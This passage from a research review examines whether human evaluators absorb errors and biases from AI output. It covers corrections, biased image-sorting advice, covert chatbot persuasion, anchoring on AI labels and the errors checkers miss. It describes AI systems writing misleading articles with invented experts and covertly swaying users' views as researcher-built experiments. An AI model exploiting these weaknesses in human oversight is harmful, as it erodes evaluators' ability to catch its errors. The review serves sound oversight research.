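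It is less clear how far the argument applies to a single figure. If the analyst crosses out 14%, she loses a number, not an explanation of why something happened, and very little else may depend on that number. The figure would matter more if she had used it to conclude that the branch was doing worse than its neighbours. Replacing it with 11% would at least prompt her to compare the branches again.

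A rater can mark a claim wrong in seconds but may need ten minutes to find out what is true, and sometimes nobody knows. Guessing is risky, because a plausible but false cause would replace the original error just as easily as a true one. If the rater can't find the answer, she can still write down why the claim is wrong, for instance that there were no storms that quarter. Detailed refutations generally reduce an error's influence more than bare retractions do, although giving an alternative cause works better still.

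Ecker and colleagues recommend that a correction start with the fact, mention the error once with a warning that it is false, explain what is wrong with it, and end with the fact again. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) notes that reminders of the error can make corrections easier to remember, and that later studies failed to replicate the backfire effect researchers once worried about, in which repeating an error makes it more familiar and therefore more believable. An evaluator's log of errors should therefore quote the false claim beside the true one. The benefit of a correction can last several weeks but sometimes fades sooner, so she may need to reread the log.

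Employers could also teach evaluators about the continued influence effect. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who received a detailed explanation of the effect before reading relied less on the outdated information, but still relied on it somewhat.

### Corrected errors from an AI

Few experiments have tested whether people go on relying on an AI's false statements after a correction. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They had ChatGPT write misleading articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The second article, used in an experiment with 620 Americans, included invented experts and statistics. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants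 rated how much they agreed, for example, that lower taxes for corporations and high earners would ultimately benefit all of society.

Some participants read an explanation, before the article, of why AI systems produce biased and invented information. Others read a correction after the article. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it described the main criticisms of the theory. A third group read both the explanation and the correction. A control group read only a few neutral sentences about economics. The figures below show how much more each group agreed with the statements than the control group did. They are calculated from the test results that Spearing and colleagues report, assuming the groups were the same size.

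| What people read with the AI's article | Remaining influence (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 |
| An explanation beforehand of how AI misleads | 0.60 |
| A correction afterwards | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.20 |

The correction alone removed less than half of the article's influence. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated it, because the remaining effect of 0.20 standard deviations was not significantly different from zero. But each group had only about 100 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to nearly half a standard deviation.

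The explanation given beforehand lowered people's trust in AI, but on its own it did not significantly reduce the article's influence. This seems to conflict with the waterworks experiment, in which knowing about a source in advance made a clear difference. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their participants didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the arguments. General distrust of a model may therefore be little help to an evaluator who can't tell which of its claims are wrong.

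ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information had even less effect. In the first experiment, with 603 people, the article's influence was 0.64 standard deviations without the disclaimer and 0.58 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Naming ChatGPT rather than a human as the article's author also made no significant difference in either experiment.

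These results are only a rough guide to factual errors in AI summaries. Agreement with a tax policy depends on inference as well as belief, and a reader could accept that some of the evidence was invented and still find the policy attractive. The correction also didn't identify the false arguments, much like a low overall score for a long answer, which shows that something is wrong but not which claims are faulty.

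Studies of deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI, distinguish more clearly between believing a video and being influenced by it. Clark and Lewandowsky report in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that such videos still affect viewers who have been warned that they are fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2026 study of fake videos of politicians. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the videos were real but did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations.

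None of these experiments had the AI withdraw its own statement, as chatbots often do when a user objects. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error, so a retraction by the model might work better than a label. But it would be less reliable than checking the statement against source material, since a model may withdraw a statement that was right.

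In the study of politicians, viewers' negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, with or without a fact-check. The viewers had stopped watching the videos by then, whereas an evaluator normally returns to the same model's output the next morning.

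## Changes in judgement that last after the AI is withdrawn

If an evaluator's judgement has drifted, she should keep making the AI's mistakes after it is withdrawn. Researchers have tested this by having people work with a biased AI, taking it away, and checking whether their own decisions keep its bias. The clearest results come from image-sorting tasks, where most answers are plainly right or wrong. Results on opinions are harder to interpret, and the longest experiment on opinions found almost no change.

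### Sorting images with a biased AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave people a simulated medical task. Each image was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells representing a patient's tissue. Half of the participants had to classify a sample as positive for an invented disease if most of its cells were dark, and negative if most were light. The other half used the opposite rule. The task was easy. People who worked alone misclassified about 6% of the samples with 40% dark cells, and fewer of the others.

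Some participants saw a recommendation above each image, supposedly from an AI. The recommendations were right for most samples but wrong for every sample with 40% dark cells. In one experiment, 199 people sorted 60 samples, and about half of the people had the AI's help. Everyone then sorted 25 more samples without it. In another experiment, 197 people sorted 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Some started with the AI and others started without it.

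Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran a similar experiment with 243 people, in which the AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. One group saw no recommendations, a second saw them, and a third saw them after reading a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of the 60% dark samples that people also got wrong.

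| Experiment | With the AI | Afterwards, alone | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 60 samples and then 25 | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, 40 samples and then 40 | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, with a warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

Without a warning, people who had used the AI made these errors about four times as often as people who hadn't. In a study of medical training, *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) also found that the errors continued without the AI. Several studies have therefore found this result, but all of them used tissue samples and had overlapping research teams. A replication by another laboratory with different material would add more evidence than another similar study.

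In the 2023 and 2026 experiments, everyone took the unaided test right after working with the AI, and the whole 2026 experiment took participants about 13 minutes. Vicente and Matute described the influence as long-term in 2023, but neither paper includes a test on a later day.

### A new rule or less attention?

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors, only the second of which would be drift. People who have relied on an AI may need time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from it.

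The pattern of errors suggests that people had learned a new rule from the AI and weren't just being careless. In the 2023 experiments, the AI wrongly classified samples with 40% dark cells as mostly dark but got samples with 30% right, as if the dividing line were at about 35% instead of 50%. Someone who had learned that line would misjudge samples with 40% dark cells but not those with 60%, whereas a careless person should get both kinds wrong, since both are equally close to the real line. When the people who had started with the AI sorted their second 40 samples alone, they misjudged 33% of the samples with 40% dark cells and 1% of those with 60%.

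The unaided tests also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer and on which the AI had never given advice. With the dividing line at 35%, these samples would count as mostly dark. People who had used the AI put an average of 3.7 out of five in that category in one experiment and 2.9 in the other, compared with 2.7 and 2.2 for people who had not. The bias had apparently spread to new cases, as a misplaced dividing line affects every case near it.

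Participants might also have remembered the original rule but assumed that the AI's advice was better. In the first of these two experiments, those who made more errors also tended to rate the AI as more accurate, but this did not happen in the second. Asking participants to state the rule at the end would have helped to distinguish a changed rule from continued trust in the AI after it was withdrawn. Many participants did know that the AI was fallible, since 58% and 81% of those asked in the two experiments said they had noticed mistakes in its advice.

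Participants had learned the correct rule only minutes before they were exposed to the AI. The judgement of a pathologist with twenty years' experience would presumably be harder to change. But evaluators often work from new rules, such as a scoring guide their employer wrote last week, and on borderline answers they may have little more to guide them than these participants did.

### Warnings before using the AI

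The 2026 paper contains two further experiments on warnings. In the first, Vicente and Matute told some of 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told the rest nothing about its accuracy. When they later worked alone, the three groups got 7%, 13% and 19% of the critical samples wrong. Those differences could be due to chance, although the group told that 20% were wrong had made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group late in the phase with the AI. In the second experiment, 198 people used the AI, and about half first read the general warning. Once the AI was withdrawn, people who had read the warning got about 14% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 28% for the others.

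In the experiment with 243 people, warned participants also made fewer unaided errors (15% against 24%), but that difference was not significant on its own. Together, the three results suggest that a warning reduces the carry-over but does not reliably remove it.

The warning had no detectable effect on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in any of the three experiments. This makes sense if a warning works by prompting people to apply a rule they know. A suspicious participant can look again at a sample with 60% dark cells and see that the AI was wrong, but she can't do that with an even split, and her sense of where such cases belong may already have moved. Evaluators are likely to have the same difficulty with answers that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

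### Faces, dots and photographs

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied how a small human bias can grow when an AI learns from it. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, but people called 53% of all the sets sad. An AI trained on these answers called 65% of new sets sad, because relying on the bias improved its predictions of noisy human answers.

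Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces with this AI. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could change their own. Before using the AI, they had called 49.9% of sets sad. In the answers they gave before seeing the AI's, that share rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. A comparison group that saw other people's answers did not become more biased. When the researchers presented the AI as a person, participants picked up less of its bias, and the share rose to 55.3%.

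In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One AI overestimated this by 25 percentage points on average. Over the 30 trials in which people worked with it, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 in an earlier set of trials without AI. The effect was small, at 0.28 standard deviations, but in a follow-up with 50 people and five times as many trials, the average error rose to 5.0 points. Working with an accurate AI improved people's own estimates by about as much as the biased one distorted them. But people thought the accurate AI had influenced them more, so evaluators can't be relied on to notice which of their habits came from a faulty model.

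In both tasks the AI was still in use while Glickman and Sharot measured the change. People could not copy an answer they hadn't yet seen, but they could predict it, and may have preferred to agree with it. Their third experiment avoided this problem. A hundred people chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing other pictures. One group saw pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, and 85% of these pictures were of white men. This group chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two groups' changes differed by 0.46 standard deviations.

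Glickman and Sharot say that how long these effects last still needs testing. In the experiment with managers, people had to guess from faces alone, so they may have treated the pictures as information about who does the job, which would be reasonable if the pictures were representative.

*Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, from the Canadian hospital SickKids, describes a nurse practitioner, Mandy Rickard, who oversaw an AI model that predicted from ultrasound images how serious a kidney blockage was. The hospital was running the model silently, meaning its predictions did not affect patients' care, but Rickard learned to anticipate them. Over three years, the share of children with the condition whom she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%. Her colleagues call this "induced belief revision".

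This change was apparently an improvement, and it was seen in one person with no comparison group. Rickard may have learned partly from collecting and labelling the data, which the hospital lists as a separate route to the same kind of change. Still, she was an experienced specialist who was watching the model and not taking its advice, so the case makes it more plausible that expert evaluators absorb a model's way of judging. It doesn't show whether they would absorb its errors as readily, since errors that caused harm might have drawn her attention.

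### Opinionated writing assistants

Some evaluators rewrite AI answers as well as scoring them. The experiments closest to this used writing assistants that favoured one side of an argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with the help of a language model set up to argue that it was or that it wasn't. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with such an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. In a survey afterwards, their stated opinions had also moved towards the assistant's view.

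Williams-Ceci and colleagues' *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found a similar change in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the change at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and reports that it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

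AI suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. An evaluator who edits a slanted answer may therefore be swayed more than one who only reads it. She may also forget that the view came from the AI, since people often forget the source of ideas they have put into their own words.

Digital Watch also reports that warnings about the AI's bias didn't prevent the change, whether people read them before or after writing. The reason may be the same as for the evenly split tissue samples, where warnings had no effect on judgements. People can't check a view on the death penalty against a measurement such as a cell count, so those who know the assistant is biased still have to work out which of its points to discount. Readers of ChatGPT's articles on trickle-down economics seem to have had the same problem.

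People answered these surveys soon after writing, when they may have wanted their answers to agree with what they had just written. A half-point change measured then could have disappeared by the following week.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested influence over a period much closer to an evaluator's working life. A chatbot covertly argued against 3,160 people's views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

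This result is serious evidence against the view that months of slanted output wear down people's judgement. The experiment was large and long, and it was designed to detect gradual influence. Fixed views are unlikely to explain the result, because the open conversation changed people's views a great deal.

Other studies confirm that open persuasion by AI can work. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026) found that leading language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost describes experiments in which a conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot moved support for US presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100, and support for a less partisan ballot measure by nearly 15. The chatbots were less than half as persuasive when they could not use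 facts. A chatbot that slips its view into a conversation about something else probably has fewer chances to use facts, which may be one reason the covert approach had so little effect.

The amount of exposure may also matter. The covert chatbot argued only when the policy came up, whereas the biased AI in the tissue experiments gave a recommendation on every sample. An evaluator who reads one model's output all day would get far more exposure than most chatbot users, though only on the subjects she works on.

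Political opinions may also resist slow influence better than category boundaries or little-known facts do. Most people have several reasons for a political view, so weakening one leaves the others intact. They also notice when somebody disagrees with them and can think of a reply. During the eight weeks, participants presumably kept reading the news and talking to friends, and much of what they read and heard would have supported their existing views. None of this protects the analyst's knowledge that a branch's claims rose by 11%. The figure doesn't come up in her conversations, and 14% would fit equally well with everything else she knows.

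These differences are plausible but untested, and the experiments differ in duration as well as subject. The studies of images and writing assistants found changes within minutes, while Velez and colleagues found almost none after two months. Perhaps a changed sense of where to draw the line between two categories would also fade over two months, as people looked at other things. An experiment could settle this by giving people a biased image-sorting AI for eight weeks and testing them without it every few days.

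Some political effects do last. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* had an AI try to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration over several turns of conversation. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but could not make them more confident. Because it discussed the issues directly with people, this result is compatible with the failure of covert persuasion.

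For evaluators, the eight-week result is most reassuring about incidental slant. A rater who checks recipes and travel plans from a model with a mild political leaning will probably keep her own political views. The result is less reassuring about a factual error she never noticed, since she had no existing view that would have led her to dispute it.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

If doctors do worse without an AI than they did before it was introduced, that is also a lasting change, but drift is not necessarily the cause. The fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4% that Sánchez reviewed comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI, covering 1,443 patients.

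The 6-percentage-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network. In an analysis that also included patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the centres introduced AI. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and speculated that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

As with any before-and-after comparison, something else could have caused the fall, such as busier doctors or patients with fewer adenomas. Later results, including those of Pedersen and colleagues, have been more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings a "reassuring signal".

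The centres had not withdrawn the AI either, and still used it for other patients. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that once they had the AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The lower rate therefore comes from unaided colonoscopies by doctors who were still using AI in others. It is unclear whether the rate would have recovered after a few weeks without the AI.

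Even if the AI did cause the fall, doctors may simply have searched less thoroughly without these systems' marks on suspected growths. Vicente and Matute could tell a general lapse from a copied bias because they knew which samples their AI got wrong. Researchers could do something similar by running the AI on video recordings of colonoscopies and having experts identify the growths it misses. If doctors had learned to overlook the same kinds of growths as the AI, their extra misses would mostly be of those kinds, whereas doctors who were only searching less thoroughly would also miss more of the growths that the AI finds easily.

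## Evidence from people who check AI answers

Few of the people in the experiments so far were asked to check an AI's work. Most watched films, took spelling tests, wrote posts or sorted tissue samples. Studies of people who do check AI answers mostly measure how many errors they miss and how far their judgements move towards the AI's. These measures are relevant to drift in the evaluators' own knowledge, but they don't measure it directly.

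### Questioning a chatbot about hard questions

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with OpenAI models from 2023. In the first, 192 people in Britain each answered four hard questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked without searching the web, and then estimated the probabilities again. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. In the researchers' earlier tests, GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

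People got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after talking to the AI, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's original answer every time. These figures imply that they rejected 72 of its 192 wrong answers and roughly 100 of its 576 right ones.

Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations in which someone had avoided the AI's error. In 20, the chatbot happened to support the right answer. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. Only one person reported already knowing the answer. People who caught errors therefore relied almost entirely on the AI's own replies and had very little reference knowledge to compare them with. Recchia and colleagues expect this method to fail when a model's mistakes are consistent with each other.

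Participants in the earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, who did beat the AI, seem to have known more of the answers. Recchia and colleagues calculated that on factual questions these participants sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People presumably asked more about harder questions, so these figures don't show that long conversations made people less accurate. On reading-comprehension questions, the number of messages made no difference.

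### Arguments for both answers

In the first experiment, half of the participants read two arguments the AI had written, one for each answer, before they questioned it. Recchia and colleagues hoped this would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

Reading both arguments did make people less inclined to follow the AI. Recchia and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI's answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds a person gave that answer. People who had read both arguments moved by an average of 1.07, compared with 1.60 for the others. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 74% after the smaller move and 83% after the larger one.

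People who had read both arguments were also right more often when the AI was wrong. Across all questions, they scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so doing better on those could not raise the total score much. Recchia and colleagues had not planned to analyze the AI's errors separately, which makes that result less certain, but they cite a similar pattern in work by Kenton and colleagues, who used weak language models as judges.

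The arguments also made readers' probabilities less accurate overall, probably because readers became less confident in an AI that was usually right.

Some false claims may also come to seem true to evaluators who work this way for months, as false history statements did to students who had tried to pick them out. One of the two arguments always supports a false answer, so evaluators would read a fluent case for something false on every question, including those the AI would have answered correctly. They may never find out which argument was right. Recchia and colleagues did not test what people remembered of the arguments, so this effect is only a possibility.

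### Research that increases confidence in wrong answers

The second experiment was closer to professional evaluation. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, most of them for $17.50 a question plus bonuses, to work through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's written answer, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

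About half of the freelancers also received research guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a sentence about crying at a funeral, the list included a suggestion to look up the exact meanings of two Lojban verbs. Recchia and colleagues separately recruited another ten people, who did the research without any AI.

| What people had | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
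|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| The AI's answer and its research guidance | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI | 73% | 12 points |

The guidance did not help. Among the first 67 people to take part, those who received it scored slightly but significantly lower (72% against 74%). The remaining 39 could earn $15 for each right answer, and the guidance made no clear difference to their scores. Experts reviewed the guidance for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only about 40% of it likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. People with the guidance moved towards the AI's wrong answers as much as people without it, but moved less towards its right ones.

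In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after research, even when the answer was wrong and they could earn a bonus for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people found support for some of the claims in an answer and took it as support for the conclusion. This is plausible because a wrong answer can contain many true statements, which a search will confirm.

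GPT-4 may also have got some questions wrong because the material online is misleading, in which case people might have reached the same wrong answers without AI. Testing this would require counting how often people who had not seen the AI's answer made the same mistakes. The ten people without AI could have provided a first indication, but Recchia and colleagues compared only that group's overall accuracy with that of the other groups.

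Their average of 73% is also very uncertain. With ten people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%, so we can't tell whether seeing the AI's answers helped on balance. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, so that nearly everyone ended up close to the AI's own 75%. If so, asking several evaluators to check the same answer would catch fewer errors than one might expect, because they would tend to miss the same ones.

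### Belief within a question and knowledge over weeks

These experiments show beliefs changing while people work on a single question. A freelancer who ended up 80% sure of a wrong answer reached that view in about half an hour, may have held it only because she trusted the AI, and might have forgotten it by the following week. Recchia and colleagues did not ask anyone the same question again later without the AI, so they did not measure drift.

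Their participants also had little relevant knowledge that could change. In the first experiment they did only slightly better than chance on their own. In the second, 16 of the 116 people reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine and 10 in law. When they came to believe a wrong answer, most were probably forming a view on something they had known nothing about. The insurance analyst who remembers that claims rose by 11%, by contrast, has a correct memory that could change.

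The second experiment lasted long enough to look for gradual change, but Recchia and colleagues report no analysis of change over the weeks. Comparing the two waves of participants would not reveal it either, because the waves had different people, instructions and pay.

The records might still contain some evidence, because each freelancer answered 48 questions in a random order and gave a probability for each one before seeing the AI's answer to it. If people were learning from the AI's answers, these unaided judgements should have become more accurate over time, or less accurate if people mostly absorbed its errors. If they were only coming to trust the AI more, their unaided judgements should have stayed about the same, but they should have changed their probabilities more after reading its answers. This would be a weak test of whether their factual knowledge changed, because a fact from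 one question probably seldom helped with another.

Recchia and colleagues also warn that a model's answer may influence evaluators who haven't seen it but can guess what it would be. An evaluator who has read a model's output for months can probably guess quite well, as the nurse practitioner at SickKids could with her hospital's kidney model. Asking such an evaluator to answer before seeing the model's answer might then protect her less from its influence than it would a newcomer.

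### Seeing the AI's label first

Many evaluators label material, deciding, for example, whether a comment is hateful or what a passage is about. Other people then treat these labels as correct when they train and test AI. To save effort, employers may have an AI suggest labels for people to review. People's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

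Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much AI suggestions change the labels people give to text. In their main experiment, people read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could give each excerpt any of 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some people worked without suggestions, while others saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen.

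Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the labels appeared on the screen. All five people agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels when they worked unaided and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found the suggestions.

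This changed what the labels seemed to show about the conversations. The people who worked unaided marked 4 of the 200 excerpts as ones where speakers talked about basing their decisions on data, while those who saw a list of GPT-4's labels marked 19.

It also made GPT-4 look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored the model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, though its own labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

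GPT-4's suggestions may sometimes have been better than people's own choices. The themes were open to interpretation, and people who labelled the same excerpts independently often disagreed, so the unaided group's labels are not a firm standard for what is correct. But the two models agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with people, which suggests that both applied some themes in a way that people don't. People who saw suggestions felt they understood the task better, yet they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as everyone else.

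In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call uncritical approval of AI labels the "rubber-stamp effect". They discuss it as a risk in evaluating search engines and do not test it, but they recommend comparing labels that people give independently with AI labels that people have reviewed. Schroeder and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, which measures the total influence of the suggestions but can't separate people who accepted a label to get through the task from people whose understanding of the theme had changed. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to remove the suggestions and see whether people kept labelling as GPT-4 did. Vicente and Matute tested people this way after they had sorted tissue samples with a biased AI.

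### Checking figures against a table

Evaluators need their memory much less when they have the source in front of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The workers had to say whether the figure shown above each table, supposedly from an AI, was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error.

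| Kind of error | Share of errors that people caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits in the figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category in the table | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

Each of these rates comes from very few examples, since there were only ten tables, but the differences are large. People usually noticed an error if they could find it by comparing two numbers. They missed more than two thirds of the errors that required them to understand the rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Opening the branch report would therefore protect the analyst well against a wrong figure. It would help less if the summary misused a term such as "net claims" and she didn't understand the term well herself.

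Everyone in the experiment saw the supposed AI's figures, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes people would have made reading the tables by themselves. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors (Beck and colleagues had measured some participants' views a week earlier). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether early experience with the AI affects later judgements. The first three figures were all correct for some people and all wrong for others. The difference had no detectable effect on how well people judged the other seven. The researchers suggest that people either already had firm views about AI or judged each table afresh.

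This is modest evidence against a rapid change in how evaluators judge, but people who missed the early errors had no reason to become more suspicious. The experiment also could not have revealed changes in evaluators' factual beliefs, because each table contained different figures and believing a false one from the first table would not lead anyone to misjudge the eighth. By contrast, the analyst's summaries repeat the same 14% figure.

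### Criteria that change during grading

Evaluators' standards can change within an hour. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes how nine professionals with experience building products on language models used EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic tests for a model's output. Most of them chose a task in which GPT-3.5 had picked out up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets and described them. The participants gave outputs a thumbs up or down, decided on criteria for a good output, and checked whether the automatic tests matched their grades.

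In one study, people grading AI outputs changed their criteria as they graded more of them, adding new criteria and changing what they meant by existing ones. The researchers called this "criteria drift". If a grader's criteria change, her first and last grades follow different standards, and she would have to regrade the early outputs to make the grades comparable.

The EvalGen study is the most direct evidence that reading AI output changes evaluators' standards of quality, but it comes from nine people in sessions of about an hour. EvalGen also used GPT-4 to suggest criteria, so some of the changes may have come from those suggestions rather than the outputs. Nobody tested whether the new criteria lasted.

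*Plausibility as Failure* describes a different change, called "cognitive drift", over three rounds of evaluation. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and failed to catch wrong answers that were well written. The researchers had deliberately changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds. The denser tasks alone could have caused this, so we can't tell from this study whether reading more AI output contributed.

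### What evaluators learn from AI output

The changes in the EvalGen study may well have been improvements. Two of the nine participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this very useful. One of them noticed rules that the instructions to the model had left out. Another participant, who had chosen criteria first, said everyone should have to read at least 20 examples before choosing. People can't foresee every way an output might go wrong, and reading real outputs shows them faults they hadn't thought of.

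Schroeder and colleagues similarly say that suggested labels might teach newcomers how to do a complex task. They leave this to future research. Results on their comprehension checks did not change, so they don't support the idea so far.

Evaluators could also come to accept the faults they see most often. Someone who has read fifty summaries with vague final paragraphs may stop marking them down because she now expects summaries to end that way. The EvalGen study can't distinguish this from learning, since it compared people's grades only with automatic tests based on those same grades. A new study could have experienced graders and newcomers judge the same new outputs, then compare both groups' judgments with what clients accept. Including outputs from an unfamiliar model would make the test stronger, because a grader who has learned what matters should judge those well too, while one who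 has merely got used to a particular model might mark them down for being different.

Evaluators may learn more reliably when they find out how an answer turned out. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate chatbot answers right after receiving them and again after a related event, such as a travel booking. Over two weeks, when people's trust in an answer changed, it usually fell. Participants attributed this to checking other sources and seeing results. The study is only suggestive, because the sample was small and consisted of ordinary users with a stake in the answers. Professional evaluators seldom revisit an answer this way, because they usually submit a rating and move on to the next output.

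### Which steps researchers have tested in evaluators

For drift to cause missed errors, each of the following steps has to happen.

| Step | Evidence from evaluators |
|---|---|
| The evaluator accepts a wrong output | Strong. Experts in the *EduPanel* study let 56% of planted errors pass, and participants in the study by Beck and colleagues missed between 18% and 69%, depending on the kind of error |
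| Her own belief or standard changes | Partial. Research made people more confident in wrong answers, but they had just read the AI's answer. Graders changed their criteria, perhaps for the better |
| The change lasts | None from these studies, which did not test evaluators later without the AI |
| She misses a later error because of it | None from these studies |

The evidence for the last two steps has to come from people other than evaluators, such as the witnesses who still remembered a chatbot's false details a week later. Researchers could easily begin to test the third step in evaluators by running a study like the one with the freelancers, then asking participants some of the same questions a month later without showing them the AI's answers.

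## What changed reference knowledge does to error detection

No study has counted the errors evaluators miss because of drift. A worked example with illustrative numbers can still show how many they might miss and what that depends on.

### An example with 1,000 facts

Suppose an AI makes claims about 1,000 facts and gets 950 right and 50 wrong. An evaluator knows 80% of the facts in each group, so she can catch 40 of the 50 errors.

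She then reads all the claims. She learns 57 (30%) of the 190 facts that the AI got right and she didn't know. Of the 40 facts that she knew and the AI got wrong, she comes to believe the AI on four (10%). The 10% is roughly the loss in Brown's experiment with invented misspellings.

| | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Facts she knows that the AI gets right | 760 | 817 |
| Facts she knows that the AI gets wrong | 40 | 36 |
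| Share of all facts she knows | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Share of the AI's errors she can catch | 80% | 72% |

She now knows more and is a worse check on this AI. The errors she can't catch have risen from 10 to 14.

More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *k* the share of facts she knows at the start, *L* the share of unknown facts she learns when the AI is right, and *D* the share of known facts she loses when it is wrong. Afterwards:

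share of all facts she knows = *k* + *a*(1 − *k*)*L* − (1 − *a*)*kD*

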